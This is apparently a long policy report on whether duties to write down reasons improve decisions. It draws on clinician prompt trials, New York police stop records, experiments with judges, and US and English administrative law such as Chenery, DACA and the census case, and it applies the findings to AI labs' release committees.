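The best field trials come from primary care, where electronic records let researchers ask doctors for a reason and then track what they do. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics cannot cure. In a 2016 trial, Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested several ways of discouraging this over 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

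*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which reports a smaller pilot trial, describes how the justification prompt worked. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, the software displayed a summary of the guidelines and a box for a reason. The clinician learned that colleagues could read the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show the line "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

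In Meeker's main trial, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of relevant visits at practices with the prompt. It also fell at practices without any of the interventions, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because their clinicians had taken the same training and knew about the study. Meeker and colleagues attributed about seven percentage points of the first group's fall to the prompt. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, notes that the pilot found no effect. But the pilot's estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a halving or a doubling of the odds of a prescription.

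The improvement faded when the researchers switched the prompts off. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) covers the research team's follow-up, in which inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from about 6% to about 10% over the next year. The prompt seems to have changed what clinicians did while it was there more than it taught them a lasting habit. This is less of a problem for a permanent legal duty than for a one-off training course.

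Trials of other decisions have had mixed results. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid*, studied painkiller prescriptions for 22,616 patients at 48 practices. All the clinicians saw guidelines when they ordered an opioid for a patient who had not recently taken one. Some also had to type a justification, others received monthly emails comparing them with their colleagues, and others had both.

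Clinicians prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the guideline-only group, 3.6% in the group asked for a justification, 2.6% in the group sent comparison emails and 1.9% in the group with both. After statistical adjustment, asking for a justification lowered the odds of a prescription by about a quarter, but the plausible range ran from a fall of more than half to a rise of 18%. The emails had a larger, statistically significant effect. The trial had little power to detect a modest benefit from written reasons because Kraemer and colleagues had planned for a prescribing rate of 20% and found one of 3.1%. The health systems had also asked them not to insert a line saying that no justification was given, which removed the embarrassment of leaving the box empty.

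Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) reported a larger success in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*. They randomised 60 practices, with 371 clinicians, and used alerts to try to reduce three kinds of needless care. The alerts warned about harms and described what good doctors do. For two of the three decisions, the clinician also had to give a reason or leave a visible note that there was none. The effects below compare annual rates with those in practices that had only brief training.

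| Decision | Written reason requested? | Starting rate per 100 patients | Effect per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer blood test in men of 76 or over | Yes | 24.9 | 8.7 fewer |
| Urine test without a specific reason in women of 65 or over | Yes | 23.9 | 5.5 fewer |
| Overly aggressive diabetes treatment at 75 or over | No | 16.8 | 1.4 fewer |

The two decisions that required a reason improved most. This fits the idea that writing helped, but the trial was not designed to separate the effect of the written reason from that of the warnings. Those decisions may also have improved more because skipping a test is easier than changing the treatment of a patient who seems stable. For the prostate test, the alerts appear to have prevented an increase. Testing barely changed in practices with alerts and rose by about eight per 100 patients in the others.

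Persell and colleagues also could not fully distinguish a drop in needless tests from better record-keeping. They counted a urine test as needless if the record contained no relevant symptom. A doctor who began entering symptoms more carefully would therefore have seemed to improve without ordering fewer tests.

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers 560 explanations from pilot studies of three such prompts, including the one for Persell's trial. The explanations averaged 29 characters, about the length of one clinician's "tolerated in past, short course". Others typed "discussed" or a version of "benefits outweigh risk". Three physicians rated the clinical appropriateness of 65% of the explanations as uncertain, though they did not see the rest of the patients' notes.

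Prompts that ask clinicians to explain an order reduced needless care in two of the larger trials, even though later readers probably learned little from the explanations. In many of the cases where the prompts worked best, the clinician probably saw the box and cancelled the order without writing an explanation. Researchers are still testing where the prompts are worth the interruption. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes the plan for a trial in which clinicians see the prompts only for patients at elevated risk of an overdose.

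### Police officers whose supervisors read the reasons

During the 2000s, New York police officers stopped, questioned and sometimes searched very large numbers of people in the street. They recorded each stop on a form of mostly check boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in their notebooks, but did not have to hand these notes in. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to copy their written reasons for each stop and submit the copies to supervisors after every shift.

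*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) analyzes about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops. On the day of the order, the rate jumped by one to five percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers found about as many weapons as before but recorded up to 120 fewer stops a day.

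Mummolo uses an interrupted time series, which compares the days just before a sudden change with the days just after. Little else that affects the success of police stops is likely to have changed on that exact day. Officers had little chance to adjust in advance, because the plaintiffs in a lawsuit had asked for a similar reform only the day before and, after ten years of asking, did not expect to get it. Officers had also made far fewer stops in 2012, but the rate at which they found weapons did not rise noticeably, so making fewer stops was not enough to explain the improvement.

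Mummolo interviewed six officers, several of whom thought the order meant that their superiors would now examine their judgment. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. Another said, "We need to protect ourselves." They described avoiding doubtful stops rather than reasoning more carefully about each one. The officers wrote their notes after making a stop, but knowing beforehand that they would have to was enough to change whether some of them made it. Since the department already required notes, having superiors read them probably mattered at least as much as writing them.

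Police officers write the records of their own stops, so Mummolo checked whether they had relabelled unsuccessful weapon stops as stops for other crimes. The figures for other crimes did not show the changes this would have caused, and he considers it very unlikely that misreporting explains the result. Unrecorded stops are harder to rule out, because if officers no longer filed forms for searches that found nothing, the records would also show fewer stops and a steady number of weapons.

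The order did not remove racial differences in how often stops turned up evidence. In Princeton University's announcement of the study, *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017), Mummolo says it is difficult to tell how long the effect lasted and that the data cover only one city. The official number of stops fell from nearly 700,000 in 2011 to fewer than 10,000 by 2020, according to *Simulating Reform* (2026). Mummolo's evidence is strongest for the first days after the order and cannot explain the whole decline, which also followed a court ruling against stop-and-frisk and a change of mayor.

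### Judges who wrote before they ruled

Neither the doctors nor the police officers had to write their reasons before reaching a view. Zhuang Liu directly tested the effect of writing reasons first in experiments with serving Chinese judges for his 2016 dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*. He gave the judges a case about a poor man who was rushing his pregnant wife to hospital by motorcycle when he hit another man. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the driver to pay compensation that he could not easily afford.

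All the judges in this experiment gave both a verdict and reasons, but one group wrote the reasons first and the other gave the verdict first. Those who wrote the reasons first were more inclined to follow the law and less inclined to let sympathy for the driver reduce the payment. Both groups produced the same kind of document, so a reader of the finished judgments alone could not have known which judges had written their reasons first.

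Another experiment in the dissertation, in which some judges were told that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously, found no effect. Liu suggests that the prospect may have been too weak to matter. That is plausible because an anonymous discussion among students puts little of a judge's reputation at risk.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave some judges material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material influenced them less if they had to write reasons before deciding. Making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect, which suggests that writing may work largely by slowing people down. When judges delegated the writing, much as some judges leave a draft opinion to a clerk, their bias grew stronger.

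These experiments count following the law as the better decision, which is reasonable for judges but would be a poor test of whether a rule is wise. They also use cases designed to provoke strong feelings, and the bias that writing reasons is meant to reduce does not always appear. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy for one side affected the result.

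### Experiments with software designers

In a 2006 software experiment, Davide Falessi, Giovanni Cantone and Martin Becker asked 50 master's students to make design decisions after a system's requirements had changed. Those who could use documented reasons for the earlier decisions chose better, both alone and in teams, and took no longer. Like Bratthall's experiment, this is much stronger evidence about reading a rationale than about writing one.

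Antony Tang, Minh Tran, Jun Han and Hans van Vliet came closer to the question in a 2008 experiment. They had some designers reason explicitly about their choices while others worked in their usual way. The designers who reasoned explicitly produced better designs.

*Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* (De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues, 2019) tested the Rationale Capture Cycle, a method that helps architects record their reasons as they design, on ten experienced architects. Those who used the method outperformed those who did not, and better rationales were correlated with better designs. With only ten people, though, one or two unusually good architects could produce such a difference. The correlation might also not be causal, since an architect who understands a problem well should be better at both solving it and explaining the solution.

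The results all point the same way, and unlike the judges' cases, the tasks involve technical trade-offs like those an AI lab faces. But none of these participants stood to gain from one answer over another. The experiments show that people trying to make a good design do so more reliably when they have to explain their reasoning. That requirement may not help much when people want a particular result.

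### When people give the wrong reasons

Someone may write a sincere rationale and still be mistaken about why they made the choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Shoppers explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the weave. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

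Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendants' characteristics, so a careful reader would have concluded that the precedent influenced the judges more than the defendant did.

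The experiment cannot show whether the judges were hiding the influence or unaware of it, but in either case, writing their reasons did not make them disclose it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges could also be swayed by factors outside the law and used various legal techniques to justify the result. Liu's finding that writing first reduces bias is compatible with these results, because a smaller bias can still not appear in the written reasons.

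Having to give reasons can make a choice worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Ratings by students who just tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters', with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons.

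Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people who search for reasons give too much weight to features that are easy to put into words, and change their minds to match. Jam is a matter of taste, and people have plenty of practice at liking food without analysing it. Nobody has that kind of practised intuition about whether a new AI model is safe, so writing down reasons is less likely to do harm there. But if an experienced tester has a vague suspicion about how a model behaves, a committee that wants everything in writing may give it less weight than a clean test score, which is much easier to write about.

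### A committee with a launch date

The members of an AI lab's release committee usually know which answer their employer would prefer. In Tetlock's terms, they face an audience with known views, and people in that position tend to agree with the audience rather than think harder. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in a more realistic commercial setting, a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could encourage them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. A safety researcher and a product manager on the same committee might each write reasons that suit their own department.

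The incentives are also the reverse of those in the medical and police studies. Doctors saved a minute by cancelling an antibiotic order, and officers lost little by letting a doubtful stop go, so a small demand for reasons was enough to make them more cautious. Delaying a model can cost a lab a great deal of money, so the effort of writing a memo is unlikely to stop a release. Fear of what a reader might do could still matter, as it did for the police, if that reader can impose a penalty. A memo written for an internal committee may have no such reader. At OpenAI, for instance, the advisory group makes a recommendation to the same leadership that decides on the release.

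Liu's judges wrote alone and had no financial interest in the verdict. Writing or waiting may have helped because anger and sympathy cool with time. Commercial interest doesn't cool in the same way, so another month of deliberation might only help the committee build a better argument for the launch. Deciding in advance which test results would stop a release might limit that. The delegation result is more worrying for labs, because senior people commonly approve long documents that their staff drafted. It comes from one experiment on judges, and a manager who questions the draft closely does more than sign it. Still, the people who approve a release may get little of the benefit of writing down reasons if somebody else writes them.

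A lab could more easily copy the order of the work. It could ask each committee member to write a page on whether to release the model, and what would change their mind, before they see the staff's draft or hear the chief executive's opinion. It could then send those pages to an outside reviewer whose views the members don't know. Nobody has tested this on a committee with a product to launch, but it would recreate two of the conditions under which writing down reasons has helped, provided the lab asks for the pages before its leaders promise anyone a release date.

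## How do courts stop government agencies from supplying new reasons afterwards?

When a US federal agency makes a rule, people harmed by the rule can usually sue, and a judge who finds the agency's explanation inadequate can cancel it. Under a principle the Supreme Court set out in 1943, the judge must ignore any better reasons the agency thinks of later. This law does not cover a private company that releases an AI model. But judges have spent eighty years trying to work out why an organisation really acted, and both their methods and the ways those methods fail apply to any duty to write down reasons.

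### From proposal to courtroom

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to limit a chemical in drinking water. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a notice of the proposed rule and invites comments. Water companies might send cost estimates, and a medical group might send a study of kidney disease. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with its contemporaneous rationale, which the Act calls a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

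Publishing the rule also closes the record, which is all the relevant material that officials considered before deciding. If the EPA finds a persuasive new study a month later, it generally cannot use the study to defend the rule. A water company can challenge the rule without waiting for the EPA to enforce it. The judge checks the statement against the record. If the explanation is inadequate, the judge normally sends the rule back to the agency, which is called a remand. The judge may cancel the rule or leave it in force while the agency fixes the explanation.

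According to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (Shapiro and Murphy, 2016), Congress expected something much simpler in 1946. The Act lets courts set aside "arbitrary" decisions, but judges of that period upheld a rule if they could imagine any reasonable set of facts to support it, so a creative lawyer could supply the reason in court. In 1971 the EPA issued its first national air quality standards three months after proposing them, with a one-page explanation. But by then judges had begun to require agencies to disclose their data, answer significant comments and explain how they had settled the main disputes. The concise statements became extremely long as agencies tried to answer every objection that a judge might take seriously years later.

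Courts can refuse to consider reasons that an agency first gives during a lawsuit. In January 1976 a federal board adopted qualifications for the actuaries who work on private pension plans, and gave no explanation. Some actuaries had already sued, and in March the board attached a "statement of reasons" to its request that the court dismiss the case. In *Tabor v. Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, refused to consider the statement. It cancelled the rules and told the board to issue new ones with an explanation. The judges thought that documents written for a lawsuit might be unreliable. They added that the actuaries could not write an intelligent request for reconsideration, a cheaper remedy than suing, without knowing the board's reasons, and that the board had lost an early chance to correct its own mistakes.

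### The Chenery rule

The rule against supplying new reasons afterwards comes from a dispute over shares in the Federal Water Service Corporation, which was reorganising in the late 1930s under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it ordered the managers to give up the shares in return for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It reasoned that the courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

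In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on court decisions that it believed barred managers from trading in their company's stock during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that the courts had never set such a rule. The SEC's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule against this trading. The justices accepted that the SEC might have been able to make its order on that basis, but they refused to uphold the order for a reason the SEC had not adopted when it made it.

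Appeals courts are more lenient with lower courts than with agencies. They will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back over a legal point they can settle themselves would waste time. But Congress gave the SEC, not the courts, the power to decide what was fair to investors. If judges supplied a new reason for the SEC's decision, they would be making that choice themselves, and the SEC might have chosen differently once it knew that its original reason was wrong.

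Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the Court was only making the SEC "use more words" and that he could not see how they would make its purpose any clearer. What happened next partly proved him right. In 1945 the SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and on the law it administered. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers still lost after four more years of litigation.

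Still, the new order gave reasons that the old one lacked. The SEC explained how managers could use their control of a company's accounts, dividends and reorganisation plans to keep the share price low while they were buying. It also explained that a ban should not depend on proof of bad intent, because bad intent is easy to hide. A critic could now dispute this argument, and other managers could see how it would apply to them.

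### What an explanation must cover

The Chenery rule works only if the agency gave reasons when it made the decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the secretary of transportation had approved funds for a highway through a park in Memphis. By law he could do so only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but he had made no formal findings on that point. Government lawyers offered sworn statements from officials, prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as post hoc and told the trial judge to examine the material the secretary had when he decided. If that didn't explain the decision, the judge could question the officials.

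The justices added that when an agency made findings at the time of its decision, a judge should not question officials about their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. An agency that records its reasons promptly therefore gives its officials some protection from cross-examination.

An explanation given on time can still be poor. The leading case on the quality of explanations, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The traffic safety agency withdrew the whole rule because it decided that most manufacturers would choose the seatbelts, which would not protect people well. The Supreme Court held that this was a reason to stop accepting the seatbelts, but that it did not explain why the agency had not simply required airbags, which the agency itself considered effective.

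Lawyers call this kind of scrutiny hard look review. Bolinder (2026) summarises the ways an agency can fail it: relying on factors outside the statute, ignoring a critical part of the issue, giving an irrational explanation or none, or reaching a decision too unreasonable to be a product of expertise. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's, and they uphold an unclear explanation if they can reasonably follow it. An agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but the agency in State Farm had to say why it rejected airbags because they were already part of the policy it was abandoning. A court can cancel an agency's decision for failing to discuss an obvious alternative, whereas software designers often leave rejected options out of their records and AI labs' policies seldom ask for them.

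### The DACA memos

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme for people who had arrived in the United States as children and were living there unlawfully. The department agreed not to deport them for two years at a time, and they could apply for permission to work and qualify for some public benefits. Some 700,000 people joined. In September 2017 the attorney general advised that DACA was illegal, and the next day the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it for that reason alone.

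Several courts ruled against Duke. One judge gave the department 90 days to explain more fully why it thought the programme was unlawful. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, answered in June 2018 with a memo that left Duke's decision in place and defended it on three grounds. First, she repeated that DACA was illegal. Second, she said it was at least legally doubtful, and that the department should avoid doubtful policies. Third, she thought that Congress should be the one to grant relief to a whole class of people, that officials should judge cases individually, and that the government should show it would enforce immigration law against everyone.

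In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency has two options when a court finds its reasons inadequate. It can explain more fully the reasons it had at the time, without adding others, or it can make a new decision for any reasons it likes, provided it follows the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen had declined to make a new decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reason. Roberts and the four justices who agreed with him therefore disregarded her argument based on legal doubt and all her policy arguments.

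Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule restrains lawyers arguing in court and should not restrain the head of a department. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". When an agency gives its reasons as it acts, the people affected can respond to them, and the public can be more confident that officials did not choose the reasons to win a case. Litigants and judges also don't have to deal with reasons that keep changing. By the time Nielsen wrote, nine months had passed and three courts had found fault with Duke's explanation.

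Roberts did not have to decide whether Nielsen believed her reasons, or whether Duke had privately shared them in 2017. A judge applying the rule only has to compare the two memos, which is quick and leaves little to argue about. But the rule excludes true late reasons along with invented ones, and it does not exclude false reasons that an official gives on time.

Roberts then examined Duke's own explanation. The attorney general's opinion on legality bound her, but he had objected to the benefits, and Duke had also ended the protection from deportation without explaining why. The government's lawyers said that the two parts belonged together. Roberts replied that they might, but that a possible reason for treating them together did not show that the department had ever considered separating them. Duke had also ignored the people who had started degrees, businesses and families while relying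 on the programme. She could have let them finish a degree or a course of medical treatment, and although she was not required to do so, she had to weigh their interests.

Everyone agreed that the department could still end DACA. *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law*, a post on Notice & Comment, a blog for administrative lawyers, emphasised this the next day. In July 2020 another acting secretary, Chad Wolf, stopped accepting new applicants and cut renewals to one year while he reconsidered the programme. The department had still not ended DACA when President Biden took office the following January and kept it. Because Duke had explained her decision poorly, the administration ran out of time to end the programme.

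The judges could at least check Nielsen's account against Duke's memo, but readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which explain some internal deployments after the fact, may have no earlier document to check them against.

### The census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued, arguing that households with non-citizens would be less likely to respond. An undercount would cost some states federal money and political representation.

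The challengers could not rely on the Chenery rule, because Ross had given his reason when he announced the decision and did not change it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices also found that the evidence supported his decision and that he had explained it reasonably.

The challengers got further because the government had filed an incomplete record. Soon after the lawsuits began, Ross added a memo in which he disclosed that he had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The challengers demanded the rest of the documents, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The trial judge also allowed the challengers to question officials, including Ross, but the Supreme Court put Ross's questioning on hold and it never took place.

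These documents showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and gave no sign that voting rights interested him. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the attorney general, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to their letter requesting the question. The Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

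Roberts, this time with the four liberal justices, concluded that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He kept the ruling narrow. Under it, officials may still arrive with a policy in mind, look for allies and ask lawyers to build a case for it. They may also have political motives that they don't mention, and a court cannot reject a genuine reason just because they had those motives too. Ross lost because the only reason he gave did not match the documents showing how he had decided.

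Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned a decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any important policy can allege hidden motives, and that courts could face endless demands for documents. So far, the best answer to him is that the ruling is narrow. An official who has a private reason can still safely publish a less important one, as long as it is sincere. Ross would probably have won if he had cared even a little about voting rights data from the start.

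A deadline for writing cannot prevent post hoc justification like Ross's memo. His staff spent months looking for a reason, and he still published it on time. The justices caught it by comparing the published reason with thousands of pages that his department had not meant to file. Agencies can usually keep their internal deliberations out of the record, so few challengers will see as much, and readers of an AI lab's published rationale see even less.

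The Court sent the matter back without forbidding the question, so Ross could have tried again with a truthful explanation. But the census could not be delayed. Denniston (2019), in *Trump team again drops citizenship question on census*, reports that the administration gave up two weeks later, saying there was no time for more litigation, and turned to existing government records for the data.

### Is the bar on later reasons worth its cost?

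Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, argues that the Chenery rule enforces a constitutional requirement, whereas many lawyers see it as a way of keeping government lawyers honest. When Congress delegates power to an agency, Stack contends, the Constitution requires the agency to state the grounds on which it uses that power. Those grounds must come from officials who are politically accountable for the decision, so even a sound argument from the agency's lawyers can't replace them. This explains why courts will uphold an act of Congress for reasons Congress never gave but won't do the same for an agency.

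The argument fits a lawyer's late reasons better than it fits Nielsen's. She headed the department and had signed her memo, so an accountable official had adopted those reasons. Roberts had to rely on the point about timing to exclude them. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defends the refusal to consider the memo, but he co-wrote a brief for the challengers and was hardly neutral.

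*Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999), the Federalist Society's summary of a 1998 debate among lawyers, reports two practical arguments against letting agencies supply new reasons afterwards. Ron Levin, a law professor, said that an agency becomes attached to a policy once it is in place and will offer any reason that keeps it there. Judge Laurence Silberman worried that judges would supply reasons themselves. A judge who likes a rule can ask the agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue some helpful point, and a lawyer who wants to win will say yes, which makes the judge's argument the agency's official position.

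Chris Wright, then the chief lawyer of the Federal Communications Commission, explained why honest agencies end up giving new reasons in court. Companies often hire new lawyers for an appeal, and these lawyers make clearer arguments than the company made during the comment period, or different ones. The agency's answer looks new because the objection is new, even when the agency is only applying its original reasoning. On this account, the rule against new reasons can reward opponents for saving their best arguments for court.

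As a compromise, Shapiro and Murphy would let an agency defend a rule with later reasons if they rest on information that the public could examine during the comment period. Suppose the EPA limited its chemical because of kidney disease, and a judge found that argument weak. If a study already in the record also showed harm to unborn children, the EPA could defend the limit on that ground without starting again, but it could not use a study that nobody outside the agency had seen.

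Some critics of the *Chenery* rule against late reasons expect that relaxing it would lead agencies to write shorter explanations, because a missing argument would no longer be fatal, and that opponents would gain less by burying an agency in comments. They also note that courts already tolerate late reasons. When a judge leaves a badly explained regulation in force while the agency repairs the explanation, the regulation survives on reasons that come afterwards. Murphy makes a broader attack in *Chenery Unmasked*, arguing that judges respond to an overly rigid rule by "cheating on Chenery". He would rather they admitted it and asked in each case whether a late reason was sensible. He disagrees with Stack that the Constitution requires the rule, and so argues that the judges who made it can change it.

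The compromise would protect the quality of the evidence, since outsiders would have had a chance to challenge the data. It would do less to ensure that officials think before they act. A limit that protects kidneys may be too weak or too strict for unborn children, and if nobody at the EPA had considered unborn children, nobody could say which limit the agency would have chosen. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the rule is defensible, but it is a serious loss to anyone who wants to know how the agency decided. The compromise would not have changed the result for DACA or the census, because neither decision followed a comment period of this kind.

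### Harmless errors and deference since 2024

The Administrative Procedure Act also requires judges to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", meaning that they should overlook mistakes that made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with automatically remanding a case whenever an agency's reasons fail. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent on the question, as the law professor Nicholas Bagley complained on Notice & Comment. In 2009 it told judges, without mentioning Chenery, to treat agencies' harmless errors as they would those in ordinary civil cases. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) it insisted on a remand in all but the most exceptional cases and did not mention harmless error.

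The Supreme Court addressed both in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured vaping liquids that their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers would be critical to their applications. It then rejected applications without evaluating the plans, and argued that evaluating them would have changed nothing. An appeals court, relying on *Calcutt*, refused to consider that defence. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider, because sending a case back to the agency can be pointless when a mistake clearly had no bearing on the decision. But The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that an agency cannot always succeed by showing that it would have reached the same result, and that the limits of the exception remain unclear.

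A judge can often tell from the record whether a mistake affected the agency's decision. But asking whether the agency would make the same decision again invites it to produce new reasons. The SEC would easily have passed this test in 1943, since it did make the same decision again. If courts widely adopted the test, little would be left of the Chenery rule.

The Court has also told judges to be more deferential. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an agency wrote more than 3,600 pages on the environmental effects of a proposed railway in Utah, but an appeals court still found gaps. The Supreme Court reversed, adding that even a flaw in such a report need not stop a project if there is no reason to think the agency would have decided differently. The ruling concerns environmental reports, but Bolinder argues for strong deference whenever judges examine whether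 an agency's decision was arbitrary.

Courts may soon let agencies offer new legal arguments while still holding them to their original policy reasons. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Chenery protects choices that belong to the agency, and the meaning of a statute is no longer one of them, so sending a case back to the agency over a purely legal argument may serve no purpose. Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit has suggested this, according to *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, a commentary on the case by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group.

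Some cases now end before a court examines the agency's reasons. *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation*, an account by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists recent decisions in which justices first asked whether a court could review the action or whether Congress had granted the power. Hickman, Pierce and Walker's *Summer 2026 Update* (2026) reports that *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal by the president, has been overruled. Stack's accountable officials will now answer more directly to the White House. That could make the census problem more common, if the official who signs the reasons is explaining a choice that the president made.

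### England allows late reasons, with suspicion

English courts do not completely ban reasons given after a decision. They expect a public authority that is being sued to explain candidly how it reached its decision, and officials routinely do so in witness statements. English law also imposes no general duty to give reasons, so an official's first full explanation may come during the lawsuit. Judges therefore have to decide which late reasons to believe.

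The leading case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1995. A family had asked the council for housing, saying that harassment by relatives had driven them from their home abroad. The council refused in a letter saying it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the family sued, the official responsible said his real view had been that they could reasonably have stayed even if it had. The court rejected this explanation. It held that an authority may clarify its reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct a slip such as a missing word, but should not replace them with reasons that contradict the original letter.

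In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a High Court judge said courts should consider whether late reasons agree with the earlier ones, whether there is a real risk that someone composed them to support the decision, how long they took to appear, and whether they came only after the lawsuit began. The judge also asked whether they were the reasons of the whole committee, since a chair who writes them up months later may be reporting only the chair's own.

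An honest official who explained a decision badly has a better chance under these questions than under Chenery. But a judge has to decide whether the official is telling the truth, usually from a written statement that the authority's lawyers helped to prepare. Nielsen's policy arguments would probably have failed in England too, because Duke had mentioned none of them and Nielsen made them after three defeats in court.

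English courts more readily let a flawed decision stand. Since 2015, judges have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the authority's mistake. This brings them close to asking what the authority would have done, which leaves room for new reasons, and the authority's own officials are usually the main witnesses.

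## Has the duty to give reasons improved government decisions?

American agencies have been explaining their rules to judges in detail for about fifty years, which should be long enough to tell whether doing so improves their decisions. The answer depends on what a researcher measures. Suppose again that the EPA wants to limit a chemical in drinking water. While writing its explanation, the agency might find that its first choice was too weak and tighten the limit. It might instead keep the same limit but issue it three years later, or issue it on the same day with 200 more pages of argument.

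The length of a written rationale is easy to measure, but delay is harder because agencies seldom record when they began work on a rule. Researchers can't directly observe whether a rule set the right limit, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether an agency changed its mind after losing in court.

### Longer explanations

The average rule has grown from about two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, in the 1970s to about ten now, according to *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026). Nearly all of the difference in length between rules comes from the preamble, where the agency explains itself. When the EPA proposed a rule in 2010 on air pollution that drifts across state lines, it used about 900 words to set out its legal authority. It used about 2,500 for a revised version in 2020. In the final preamble to its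 2015 rule on carbon emissions from power plants, the same discussion resembled a lawyer's brief, running to 14 pages and citing more than 20 court cases.

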